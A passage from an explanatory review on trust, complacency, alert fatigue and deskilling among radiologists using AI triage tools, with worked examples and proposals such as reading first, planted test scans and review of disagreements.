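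Only two of the 65 trusted the tool when it contradicted them. That low level of trust may be fairly well calibrated. In 1,000 head CTs at 2% prevalence, the example tool flags 18 of the 20 bleeds. A radiologist who finds 90% of bleeds would overlook about two of those 18, if the radiologist's misses are independent of the tool's. The tool also flags about 59 clear scans, so when the radiologist sees nothing on a flagged scan, the chance of a bleed is only about 3%. The radiologist is right to doubt the flag, but a 3% chance of a missed bleed still justifies a second look. The survey didn't ask whether radiologists took one.

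Four of the 65 respondents (6.2%) admitted to searching less thoroughly, none of them a neuroradiologist. Del Gaizo and colleagues warn against treating this figure as a measure of behaviour, because radiologists may be reluctant to admit to carelessness. False flags seem to have affected more respondents. Twenty said that frequent false flags made them second-guess their own decisions, and 21 felt legally vulnerable if they overrode the tool. Only 13 wanted more feedback or training.

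An earlier study of the tool by the same group, *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024), assessed the tool's accuracy and radiologists' reading times on 61,704 consecutive head CTs. It compared scans from August 2021 to May 2022, before the tool arrived, with scans from January 2023 onwards. RSNA's *VA National Teleradiology Program Noncontrast Head CT for AI ICH Evaluation (2021–2024)* (2024) describes this network for US veterans as a low-prevalence setting, which makes the complaints about false flags plausible.

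Together, the two studies provide objective reading times and radiologists' opinions. But the survey was anonymous, so nobody can check whether the radiologists who distrusted the tool also read differently. The earlier study compared two periods, so changes in staff or patients could also have affected reading times.

### What raised and lowered trust

Chupetlovska, Georganta and colleagues (2026), in *From resistance to reliance*, interviewed 18 radiologists at hospitals in Amsterdam and Zurich, out of 23 invited. All had used AI in clinical work or research, on tasks such as finding lung clots and assessing breast lesions. The interviews lasted about half an hour.

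All 18 said saving time affected whether they would use a tool, and 17 said accuracy and reliability were important for trust. Slow software, confusing displays and too many false alarms put them off. Three would tolerate some false alarms if they could check them quickly and the tool caught findings a human might miss. Two said they wouldn't use even a very accurate program if it slowed them down much, while three would give up some time if patients benefited.

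Much of their trust came from sources other than their own experience. Sixteen cared which institution was behind the tool and generally preferred universities and hospitals to companies. Eleven wanted published evidence or large trials, and ten were influenced by colleagues' opinions. Ten trusted a tool more if clinicians had helped to develop or test it, including by testing it at their own hospital. This suggests shadow running could raise trust simply because the department did it, which would be a problem if the results were poor and nobody passed them on.

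Seven radiologists raised the risk of relying too much on AI, mostly as a problem for the future. One expected to be more alert when using AI, because they would want to catch its mistakes. As with the teleradiologists, these are predictions and impressions of their own behaviour. Chupetlovska and colleagues spoke to each radiologist only once, so they couldn't observe whether trust rose or fell with use.

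### Does supervised experience improve decisions?

The argument that supervised experience builds trust and that trust leads to better decisions combines three separate claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

The first is that experience raises stated trust. Testing this would require questioning the same clinicians before and after they used a tool, but the interviews and the teleradiology survey questioned people only after they had started using AI. The teleradiologists' low opinion of their tool shows that routine use doesn't guarantee trust, but without an earlier survey nobody knows whether their opinion had fallen. If they had started out expecting most flags to be right, a fall would have made their trust better calibrated.

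The second claim is that experience improves decisions. Testing it requires comparing the same readers early and late in their use of a tool, on similar scans, with separate scores for flagged and unflagged ones. The Maryland study instead compared reading with and without the tool, and the Singapore radiologists had a month of practice but no accuracy test before or after it. Any improvement over several months could also come from a software update or from the radiologists getting better at reading head CTs in general. Years of use could also have quite different effects from the first few months.

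The third claim, that supervision causes either change, needs a randomised comparison. In a group of hospitals, half could begin with shadow running, show radiologists the results and then review disagreements every week. The other half would switch the tool on after the manufacturer's usual training. Researchers should randomise whole departments, because radiologists talk to each other, and more than half of those interviewed said that colleagues' opinions affected their trust.

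Such a trial couldn't rely on real missed bleeds to measure the result, because there are too few of them. Suppose supervision halved the share of the tool's misses that radiologists also overlook, from 10% to 5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, each group would need about 430 bleeds that the tool had missed, even before allowing for differences between hospitals. A hospital with 20,000 head scans a year would have about 40 such bleeds, as calculated earlier, so each group would need nearly eleven hospital-years of scans. A more practical trial would record trust and daily use in the departments, then give both groups the same reading test with planted errors.

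## When does familiarity turn into complacency?

After a few months with a triage tool, a radiologist has mostly learned that it is usually right. At the hospital where 2% of head CTs show bleeding, only about one in 460 unflagged scans contains a bleed, so nearly every unflagged scan the radiologist reads is reassuring. Familiarity becomes complacency if the radiologist responds by checking less than the tool's error rate warrants. Laboratory experiments show how this can happen, but they also suggest that a run of correct outputs is not enough to cause it.

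### The trust feedback loop

Reichenbach and colleagues describe two feedback loops. In the first, an aid gives correct advice, so its user trusts it more and puts less effort into checking. Because the advice is usually right, the skipped checks cause no trouble, which encourages the user to skip more. Lüdtke and Möbus, whom Reichenbach's group cites, call a similar process "learned carelessness". In the second loop, the user notices that the aid has failed, trusts it less and checks more.

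In triage, a radiologist might find no blood on several hundred unflagged scans and start scrolling faster through the last slices. Nothing bad seems to happen, so the habit sticks. The second loop starts only if the radiologist learns of a bleed that the tool missed.

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, by Parasuraman and Manzey, instead emphasises competition between tasks for a person's attention. On this account, a busy radiologist who trusts the AI has a reason to shift attention from unflagged scans to other tasks, such as answering a ringing telephone. The review also attributes complacency to the person, the situation and the automation together, so laziness or inexperience alone does not explain it.

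The two accounts are compatible but imply different warning signs. If the feedback loop is the main cause, a department should worry most about readers who have seen a long run of correct outputs. If attention matters more, it should also worry about new users on a busy shift and readers who complete every checking step without paying attention.

### Five correct diagnoses or twenty

Reichenbach's group tested the feedback loops with 88 engineering students, using the spacecraft simulation described earlier. As in Bahner's experiment, the students first learned to diagnose faults by hand, and the researchers warned them all that the aid could be wrong. Only students who passed a skills test took part. Once a student confirmed a diagnosis, the aid carried out the repair.

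The students were in four groups of 22. In two of the groups, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. A student who accepted it would soon find out, because the alarm stayed red after the repair. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, followed by a final wrong one. The other two groups had the same runs of correct diagnoses without the early failure. All the students expected a session of two and a half hours, so they couldn't guess when it would end.

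| Wrong diagnosis at the start | Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| No | 5 | 6 of 22 (27.3%) |
| No | 20 | 3 of 22 (13.6%) |
| Yes | 5 | 0 of 22 |
| Yes | 20 | 2 of 22 (9.1%) |

These results give the overall error rates mentioned earlier, 20.4% without a previous failure and 4.5% with one. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.049 on an exact test, which suits small counts), but it depends on very few people. One more error among the students who had seen a failure would raise the p-value to 0.12.

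The number of correct diagnoses the aid had given made no significant difference. Six of 44 students made the error after 5 correct diagnoses, and five of 44 made it after 20. Among students who had never seen the aid fail, errors were less common after the longer run, the opposite of what the first loop predicts.

This result is weak evidence against the claim that exposure alone quickly causes complacency. The counts are compatible with anything from about 17 percentage points fewer errors after the longer run to 12 points more. Twenty diagnoses in two hours are also very few compared with the thousands of scans a radiologist reads in a year, so the experiment could easily have missed a slow decline over months.

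The researchers also tracked trust and checking in the two groups that worked for two hours. In the group without an early failure, trust rose over the first three half-hour blocks, but checking did not fall significantly. These students opened an average of 92.0% of the readings they needed. In the group with an early failure, trust dropped sharply after the failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Their checking stayed high throughout, averaging 97.4%.

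The experiment therefore supports two links in the loops, since correct advice raised trust and a failure led to more checking. It doesn't support the link between them, in which rising trust reduces checking. Trust had largely recovered by the end of the session, but the students were still checking carefully, so a department shouldn't use trust ratings to decide whether the effect of a failure has worn off.

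### Looking without seeing

Of the 11 students who followed the aid's final wrong diagnosis, six had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other five had opened every reading needed to prove the aid wrong. As soon as each student decided, the simulation stopped and the researchers asked what the readings had shown. Four of the five could not report them correctly, and three of these said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much lower. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but couldn't clearly explain why he had followed it.

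By contrast, only 4 of the 77 students who caught the error had trouble recalling what they had checked. Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that some people look at contradictory information without taking it in. Memory could explain part of the result, since a student who had just accepted the aid's wrong diagnosis might "remember" the normal nitrogen flow it implied.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two experiments. The second is the one with the 88 students, so it adds no independent support. The first is a separate check with 56 students, of whom 14 worked without an aid throughout and 42 used one of three versions of the aid, which differed in how much of the work they did. After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students (43%) followed it. Thirteen of the 14 students without an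 aid diagnosed the same fault correctly, so it was not especially hard to diagnose.

In this experiment, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings. The 18 spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while students who caught the error slowed down when the readings contradicted the aid. Manzey and colleagues take this as further evidence of looking without seeing. But the students who slowed down may have done so because they had already noticed the contradiction. The two groups had worked at the same pace while the aid was right, so a supervisor could not have predicted from their earlier speed who would make the error.

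With the most automated aid, 5 of 14 students (36%) followed the wrong diagnosis after 18 correct ones in the first experiment, and 3 of 22 (14%) did so after 20 correct ones in the second. Greater exposure to correct diagnoses can't explain the higher rate in the first experiment, because those students had seen fewer of them. The gap may be due to chance or to differences in the procedure.

The image-viewer logs suggested earlier would also not detect inattentive checking. If a radiologist scrolls through every slice of an unflagged head CT while thinking about the next phone call, only a scan already known to contain a bleed would reveal the problem.

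### Reliability, workload and effort

Highly reliable aids can encourage complacency because people rarely see the failures that would remind them to check. In the earlier experiment by Bahner's group, most students who had practised with a perfect aid did not notice the first time it failed to raise an alarm. In Reichenbach's experiment, participants kept checking carefully through 20 correct diagnoses after one early failure. Complacency may therefore depend more on whether people have seen the aid fail at all than on how many times they have seen it succeed.

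Complacency can reduce the benefit of a better tool, but it would have to be severe to make a worse tool preferable. Suppose a new version of the example tool raises sensitivity from 90% to 98%. At 2% prevalence, it would miss 0.4 bleeds per 1,000 scans instead of 2. If radiologists overlooked 10% of the bleeds the old tool missed, they would have to overlook more than 50% of those the new tool missed before more unflagged bleeds went unreported.

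Checking less is not always complacency. The students in Manzey's first experiment gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but kept opening about 93.5% of the essential ones. Manzey and colleagues see this as more efficient checking. A radiologist can likewise save time safely by no longer measuring something irrelevant to the diagnosis, but not by no longer looking at the top of the brain.

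The review by Parasuraman and Manzey strongly supports a role for workload in complacency, but neither student experiment tested this directly, because neither varied the number of side tasks. Students with the most automated aid immediately improved at a side task, recording a reading every minute. They also sent the correct repair order after 21 seconds on average, compared with about 28 for students with the other aids. This suggests that they moved some of their attention from the diagnosis to other work. But they were no more likely than the others to follow the wrong diagnosis. In Aubreville's pathology experiment, time pressure also did not make experts abandon correct judgements more often. A busy shift could plausibly make complacency in triage more likely, but nobody yet knows how large the effect is.

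Checking also declined when it took more effort. In Manzey's first experiment, students completed 97.6% of the necessary steps when they had to open only two readings. This fell to 93.1% for three or four readings, and to 91.1% when they also had to adjust the system and watch the result. The last drop was largest with the most automated aid. Most students using it still opened the readings but tended to leave out the adjustments. For a radiologist, the equivalent might be scrolling through the scan but not opening last year's images, especially if they take a minute to load.

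### Rare findings and unseen errors

Evans's group found that readers miss more cancers when cancer is rare, but complacency is only one possible reason. A reader who expects almost every scan to be normal may search just as thoroughly but demand stronger evidence before reporting a finding. Half the mammograms in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* showed cancer, and the paper suggests that readers gradually realised this and became more willing to call a mammogram suspicious.

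When the same readers later had AI output, they missed 39 cancers they had caught without it and caught 16 they had previously missed. Most of the changes from suspicious to normal involved findings they had originally rated only mildly suspicious, and they rarely changed their minds about the most suspicious ones. This looks more like readers raising their threshold for calling a finding suspicious than giving up the search. Average reading time fell from 21 to 13 seconds, so reduced searching may have contributed, but the session with AI always came second and the readers might have been faster anyway.

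A triage tool could produce both effects on unflagged scans. Eye tracking could help to tell them apart, although a reader who looked at a bleed and didn't report it may have either dismissed it or, like the students, looked without seeing it.

Errors that nobody notices do the most to sustain the first loop. Suppose a radiologist at the hospital with 2% prevalence reads 20 unflagged head CTs every working day. About once every 23 working days, one of those scans will show a bleed that the tool missed. If the radiologist overlooks 10% of these bleeds, that is about one a year. If growing complacency doubles the share to 20%, it is about two. Even if the hospital eventually discovered every one, neither the radiologist nor a supervisor could tell whether an increase from one to two was due to complacency or chance. A radiologist who hears about an overlooked bleed three weeks later may not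 remember the scan or whether the tool had flagged it.

### How false flags lead to the opposite problem

Familiarity can also make people use a tool too little. Alert fatigue is the tendency to respond more slowly to warnings, or ignore them, after too many have been false or unimportant. After false flags have interrupted them enough times, radiologists no longer think it worthwhile to open the next flagged scan immediately.

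Low prevalence makes long runs of false flags more likely. At 2% prevalence, about 77% of the example tool's flags are false, and there is a 7% chance that the next ten will all be false. At 10% prevalence, that chance is about one in 18,000. A radiologist at a hospital with 2% prevalence will soon see such a run and could reasonably wonder whether the tool is broken, even though it is performing as expected from its accuracy figures.

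The evidence that this changes what radiologists do is thin. The teleradiologists were annoyed by false flags, but their complaints don't show that they responded more slowly. *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* is an interview study of a tool that prioritises chest X-rays in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). With experience, staff found the tool's sensitivity and the accuracy of its interpretations more troublesome than they had expected, but their worries about liability and their jobs mostly eased.

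To detect alert fatigue, a department could track each month how long radiologists take to open flagged scans, adjusting for workload. Slower responses would matter even if many flags were false, because correctly flagged patients would lose the tool's main benefit.

Alert fatigue does not protect against complacency, because false flags are easier to notice than missed bleeds. A radiologist discovers a false flag as soon as they search the scan and find no blood, but learns of a bleed the tool missed only if they find it themselves or somebody reports it later. Ordinary experience can therefore make flags seem less reliable, and unflagged scans safer, than they are.

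### Changes over months in imaging departments

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports reading times from a large working programme in Germany. Radiologists could see which examinations the AI had rated normal before opening them.

| AI's assessment | Median reading time |
|---|---|
| Normal | 16 seconds |
| No confident assessment | 30 seconds |
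| Highly suspicious, with a prompt to look again | 99 seconds |

Radiologists who spend less time on examinations rated normal are not necessarily being careless. These mammograms were probably easier, and the prompts required radiologists to take a second look. The researchers couldn't measure reading times in the group without AI, so nobody knows how quickly radiologists would have read the same mammograms without the rating. The software also offered a list of only the examinations rated normal, so that radiologists could read them faster one after another, and this design encourages speed whatever the radiologist thinks of the AI.

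Radiologists who could see the normal rating found fewer cancers among those examinations, although the gap could be due to chance. They recalled slightly more of these women, but biopsies were less common, at 5.3 per 10,000 compared with 8.0. Complacent reading alone is a less likely explanation, because it should have reduced recalls as well. The rating may have influenced decisions after the recall, or the two groups of women may have differed.

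The groups quite possibly differed, because radiologists chose which software to use for each examination. Some used the AI software for examinations rated normal and switched to their usual software for the rest. A few may also have switched when an examination rated normal looked suspicious, which would have moved cancers into the group without AI.

The researchers suggest that the normal label might make automation bias useful by discouraging unnecessary recalls. That would help healthy women but could harm the few whose cancer the AI had missed. They describe the data as coming from a learning phase and say that radiologists' behaviour might change with familiarity. Comparing each radiologist's reading times and detection in the first and later months would show whether it did.

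In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) had four readers at each of two NHS organisations review 180 old chest X-rays in ten sessions over three months. Readers accepted the AI's output if they agreed with all its findings, and otherwise rejected it. At the first site, where the readers were experienced radiographers, agreement started at about 72% and did not increase. At the second, where they were senior radiology trainees, agreement rose, as estimated by the statistical model, from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth (p = 0.02).

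In the abstract, Luis and colleagues say that this rise suggests growing automation bias, but they are more cautious in the discussion. They had no independent answers for the X-rays, so they can't tell whether the trainees were accepting more wrong outputs or more correct ones. The trainees didn't see the original reports either, so they had little chance to learn from outcomes. They may simply have got used to how the AI describes findings and stopped rejecting outputs over small points.

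Only one of the four trainees showed a clear rise in agreement with the AI over time, and another agreed with it less. Neither change crossed the researchers' warning limits. Luis and colleagues suggest that workload may help explain the difference between the sites, because the trainees fitted the reviews around clinical and on-call work while the radiographers had dedicated sessions. That fits the attention account, but the two groups also differed in profession and experience, and no patient's treatment depended on the answers.

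In staff surveys for *Artificial Intelligence for Detecting Pulmonary Embolisms via CT*, the share of respondents who felt more secure in their reporting because of software for detecting lung clots rose from 46% to 78% in six months. They didn't come to value the software more, though. Over the same period, the share who wanted to keep it fell from 62% to 56%, and the share who would rather have an extra trainee doctor rose from 71% to 89%. The added reassurance might lead to complacency, but it might also be justified, and the surveys didn't measure checking or accuracy.

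One radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* described learning where a chest X-ray tool often went wrong and rechecking those areas more carefully. That would be calibrated trust if the radiologist had identified the right areas. But people can learn only from errors they notice. A radiologist who has often seen the AI mistake a nipple shadow for a nodule will learn to check for that, but may never learn that the AI misses a type of nodule the radiologist also overlooks.

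### Lost skill

Complacency affects how people work while they depend on a tool, whereas deskilling, or lost skill, leaves them less able to do the task without it. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can draw a box around a possible growth on the screen.

A 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, summarised in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced AI. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

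The decline is worrying, but the study doesn't establish that AI caused it. The study had no comparison group of centres without AI, so the season or a change in patients could have contributed. If doctors tended to use AI for patients more likely to have adenomas, for example, the remaining patients would have had fewer.

A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and finally after it was taken away. The table shows the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

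| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Their rate afterwards was higher than their original one, but the difference disappeared in an analysis that allowed for differences between doctors. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, so the other four had a large influence on the average. Among experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the original odds (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), so the trial can't rule out a modest decline.

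The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss might fade once the AI is gone. They also cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the screen when they used AI. A doctor used to waiting for the AI's box might still search less actively when the AI is off. That would be a habit carried over from aided work, and the doctor's underlying ability might be intact.

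In Manzey's first experiment, students didn't become worse at diagnosing faults by hand after using an aid for two hours. The only sign of lost skill was in stabilising the system manually, and only in the group whose aid had done that for them. A triage tool leaves the reading to the radiologist, so it might threaten reading skill less than software that marks the lesion. But it takes over some of the decisions about which scan to open first, so radiologists might be out of practice at spotting an urgent request when the software is down.

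A hospital could distinguish complacency from lost skill by giving radiologists a reading test before they start using the tool and another a year later, with new scans of equal difficulty. The invented figures below show how many bleeds a radiologist might find out of 40 that the tool failed to flag.

| When tested | Tool hidden | Tool visible |
|---|---|---|
| Before routine use | 32 | 32 |
| A year later, if complacent | 32 | 24 |
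| A year later, if less skilled | 24 | 24 |

A complacent radiologist can still find the bleeds but finds fewer when relying on the tool, while one who has lost skill finds fewer with or without it. The test would probably miss a carried-over habit like the one that may have affected the Polish doctors, because radiologists who know they are being tested can go back to searching carefully during the test. To detect such a habit, the hospital would need to examine the radiologist's ordinary work on days when the tool happened to be unavailable.

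## What keeps clinicians checking after training ends?

A radiologist may finish training with the habit of searching every unflagged head CT carefully, then gradually lose it because the tool is nearly always right and its misses are rarely discovered. A department can try to preserve the habit by changing when radiologists see the AI's output, planting test scans in their daily work, or showing them where they and the tool disagreed. All three methods take up reading time. Researchers have mostly tested them on students, airport security officers and mammogram readers, so it is uncertain how well they suit triage.

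### Reading the scan first

The most direct measure is to have radiologists search the scan and record an answer before seeing the AI's output, then let them revise their answer. *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* (Conti, Capetti and colleagues, 2026) reports that readers in the MASAI trial of mammography screening looked at each mammogram first without the software's marks and then with them. Screening with AI found 244 cancers, compared with 203 in the group with standard double reading. But the trial compared two whole screening procedures, so it can't show how much the reading order contributed.

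Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, tested whether it matters when readers see the software's marks. Twenty students with no training in mammography judged 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer, in each of two conditions. In one condition the marks appeared with the mammogram, and in the other they appeared only after the student had given a first answer. The software's mark was in the right place for 60 of the 100 cancers, in the wrong place for 20 and absent for 20. Students missed fewer cancers when they answered first, without raising more false alarms, and answering first helped most when the mark was in the wrong place.

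In a separate experiment, also with 20 students, participants could choose whether to see the marks after their first answer. They asked for them on only 34% of mammograms and were not significantly more likely to ask when a cancer was present. They missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% when the marks appeared automatically, but raised fewer false alarms (17% compared with 30%). A department that adopts this order should therefore show the AI's output after every first answer, since people seem to be poor judges of when they need it.

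The first reading can also become careless if the reader expects the AI to catch whatever they miss. Kunar cites an eye-tracking study by Du-Crow and colleagues in which people searched less of the image before seeing the software's marks than people without the software did. One of Kunar's students, whose data she excluded, answered within a fifth of a second on 82.5% of trials when the marks were optional.

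Reading first fits triage poorly, because the radiologist knows whether a scan has a flag before opening it.

### Hiding why a scan moved up

One partial solution is to move the scan up the list without saying why, and show the flag only after the radiologist has recorded a first reading. This seems technically feasible, since the brain-bleed tool mentioned earlier reordered the list without radiologists knowing. Hiding the flag at first may also cause little delay, because the neuroradiologists in O'Neill's study opened flagged scans sooner only once the software moved them up the list.

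How much this conceals depends on which other scans are at the top of the list. At 2% prevalence, the example tool flags 77 of every 1,000 head CTs, and 18 of those show bleeding. If only flagged scans move up, a scan at the top has a 23% chance of showing bleeding, the same as a scan with a visible flag. If doctors' requests also move up 150 unflagged scans, one of which shows bleeding, that chance falls to about 8%, and the radiologist can't tell which scans the AI chose.

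The scans lower down are a bigger problem because radiologists can still infer from their position that neither the software nor the doctor marked them as urgent. Hiding the reason could reduce commission errors on flagged scans, but it would do less to stop radiologists from relying on the absence of a flag.

For some conditions, staff other than the radiologist need to know why a scan was flagged. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Radiology Workflow* cites a deployment for blocked brain arteries in which the time from the scan to notifying the stroke team fell by 22 minutes. A hospital could alert that team and hide the flag from the radiologist, but the team might well call the radiologist to ask about the scan.

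### Forcing a decision

Making people answer before they see the AI's answer is one example of a cognitive forcing function, an interruption designed to make them think analytically. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) compared such interruptions, including this one, with simply explaining the AI's recommendations. Participants followed wrong advice significantly less often with the forcing functions. However, they tended to perform better with the designs they liked less, so users may resist the designs that help them most. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

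In Kunar's second experiment, committing first helped with medical images, much as it had with general decisions. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which concerns AI-assisted writing, warns that too much disruption can increase mental effort and reduce performance.

A hospital could require radiologists to confirm that they have checked certain areas before they sign off a scan the AI has not flagged. Laboratory research on searching for rare targets gives reasons to doubt that this would help much. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several failed attempts to stop people missing more targets when targets are rare. Making people wait before answering did not remove the problem, and showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at did not make their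 searches more thorough.

A tick box is also easy to complete without looking. Asking clinicians for the probability of bleeding might work better, because the hospital could later compare their answers with the outcomes. However, the physicians in Sakamoto's study gained nothing from having to judge the AI's list in every case.

### Planted images in airport screening

Airport officers who inspect baggage X-rays face a similar problem, because they almost never see a real bomb. Airports address this with threat image projection, a system that inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. If the officer spots it, a message immediately reveals that it was a test. The system also records the share of planted threats each officer finds. Under EU rules, officers at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they resume screening.

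Planted images have to look real, or officers may learn to spot fakes instead of threats. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022), Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger asked 51 officers to rate 600 planted images from their own airport. The officers judged that 34% contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of images with a threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a threat in a bag. Officers at this airport found 88% of planted threats on average, and some of those may have been easy to recognise as fakes.

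Keeping the images current also takes work. The UK Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists a centrally developed and approved library for use on the country's screening equipment.

The evidence that planted images improve detection of real threats is limited. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system compared with airports that didn't, and officers said it made the work more engaging. But the system's performance data are classified, so outsiders can't easily check how large the benefit is or which settings produce it.

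In Becker's own experiments, students searched for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of displays contained a T. In some blocks, the researchers added 50 displays that always contained a T to the 250 ordinary ones, and told students after each added display whether they had found it. Students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, without more false alarms.

However, when students searched for both Ts and Os but the planted displays contained only one of the two letters, they became no better at finding the other. In a later experiment, eye tracking showed that students looked first at items resembling the letter they had seen most often in planted displays, but did not inspect significantly more items overall. This may explain why the benefit was narrow. Planting only one kind of bleed could likewise help radiologists find only that kind.

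*Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* was less encouraging. Volunteers searched images for simulated tumours, and adding planted targets raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. Hits and false alarms both rose, so the volunteers had mainly become more willing to report a tumour. The researchers decided against recommending a clinical trial. But they had compared one reader using planted images with two readers without them, and readers distinguished tumours from other images about equally well in both arrangements. The result therefore doesn't show that planted images are useless to a reader working alone.

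### Would planted scans be acceptable in a hospital?

Evans and colleagues have already planted 100 mammograms in a hospital's live screening list, using invented names and record numbers and blocking the reports from entering official records. All 14 radiologists had consented to the study, and none said they had recognised a planted case. The researchers suggest that a routine version could be used to audit individuals or whole departments, though they found the process difficult to set up.

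Their method would need changes to keep radiologists checking head CTs. Radiologists learned that a mammogram was planted only if they tried to file a final abnormal report, so those who missed a cancer got no immediate feedback. A hospital would need to tell radiologists when they missed a planted bleed. It would also need to tell them a bleed was planted as soon as they marked it, before they called the emergency department about a fictitious patient.

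The mammograms were also screening exams, which radiologists read hours or days later. But a planted head CT could delay the reading of a real emergency scan, so the system should add one only when no urgent scan is waiting. It should use a complete, anonymised scan under an invented name, and never insert an artificial bleed into a current patient's images, as airports do with artificial threats in images of real bags. With these safeguards and the radiologists' agreement, planted scans seem acceptable, but hospitals would need to monitor whether they make real patients wait longer.

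The reading time depends on whether the aim is to test radiologists or to change what they expect. At the hospital with 20,000 head CTs a year and a 2% prevalence of bleeding, the AI leaves about 18,460 scans unflagged, and 40 of those show bleeding.

| Planted bleeds a year | Planted scans as a share of all unflagged scans | Unflagged scans with bleeding, including planted ones | Extra reading at three minutes a scan |
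|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2% | 0 |
| 340 | 1 in 55 | 2% | 17 hours |
| 3,700 | 1 in 6 | 17% | 185 hours |

The last row matches the rate at which Becker's group planted displays in the first experiment. Nobody knows whether the much cheaper middle option would make radiologists search more carefully. It would give each of ten radiologists 34 planted bleeds a year, and even one who found them all could miss up to 8% of such bleeds in the long run. The hospital would also need a shared library, because its own tool misses only about 40 bleeds a year and radiologists would start to recognise repeats.

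### Feedback on disagreements

Reviewing real disagreements between clinicians and the AI doesn't require invented patients, and it can lead users to check more carefully by showing them the tool's failures. One staff member in *Patient and staff acceptability of an artificial intelligence software* described finding several cancers that the chest X-ray tool had missed, and said this was worrying. A regular review would let colleagues also learn from such cases.

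The interview study *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* found that comparing AI results with radiologists' reports was a fairly common way to evaluate a tool, because it is relatively simple. Ten participants were not monitoring AI, largely because many of their projects were still at an early stage. The study recommends encouraging users to share discrepancies so that colleagues can learn from them.

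At the hospital with 20,000 head CTs a year, the tool raises about 1,176 false flags and 360 correct ones. If radiologists reject all the false flags and miss 5% of the flagged bleeds, they will overrule 1,194 flags, including 18 on scans that do show a bleed. Re-reading all the overruled scans would take about 60 hours and find one missed bleed for every 66 scans. Re-reading random unflagged scans that radiologists reported as clear would find about one in 4,600, as calculated earlier.

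Reviewing overruled flags is an efficient way to find patients who need help. But the radiologist was right to overrule 98% of them, so the department should also circulate cases in which the tool missed a bleed, about three a month.

Sorting errors by cause makes them more useful for teaching. In *Educational insights of artificial intelligence assisted chest radiograph interpretation*, an independent radiologist re-examined an AI's discrepancies and traced many false positives to normal structures, such as nipples, shoulder blades and blood vessels seen end-on.

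The tool and the radiologist will sometimes miss the same bleed. A hospital could run a second program on finished reports, much as *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs* did to look for missed findings on chest X-rays. The second program should come from a different developer, because one with the same weaknesses would miss the same bleeds. But radiologists might search less carefully if they knew another check would follow.

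### When to repeat training

The spacecraft experiments show that practice with an aid's failures can change behaviour in the short term, but they do not show how long the change would last in a hospital. In airport security, international rules require recurrent training, and *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* cites several studies in which officers needed it to keep detection high. But that training teaches officers to recognise prohibited items, and a radiologist's ability to recognise blood may last much longer than the habit of looking for it on unflagged scans.

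Some of the benefit of practice could fade quickly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that the effect of briefly making targets frequent wears off within a few dozen trials. If a practice session works only by making missed bleeds seem common, an annual refresher won't sustain careful searching. Knowledge of where the tool fails might last longer, but that needs testing.

A department could find a suitable retraining interval by randomly assigning radiologists to a retest after three, six or twelve months. Each radiologist should take only one retest, because the test also gives them practice. Until such results exist, a fixed annual date for retraining would be a guess, and it would be better to retrain radiologists when the share of planted bleeds they find falls.

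A software update is another good reason to keep checking, because it can make earlier training misleading. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) advises auditing AI locally, especially after updates. Suppose a hospital runs the old and new versions of its tool on 200 archived bleeds. The old version misses 20 and the new one misses 10, but six of those 10 are bleeds near the base of the skull that the old version caught. Although the tool has improved overall, radiologists who learned to look for thin bleeds along the skull may now be searching in the wrong place.

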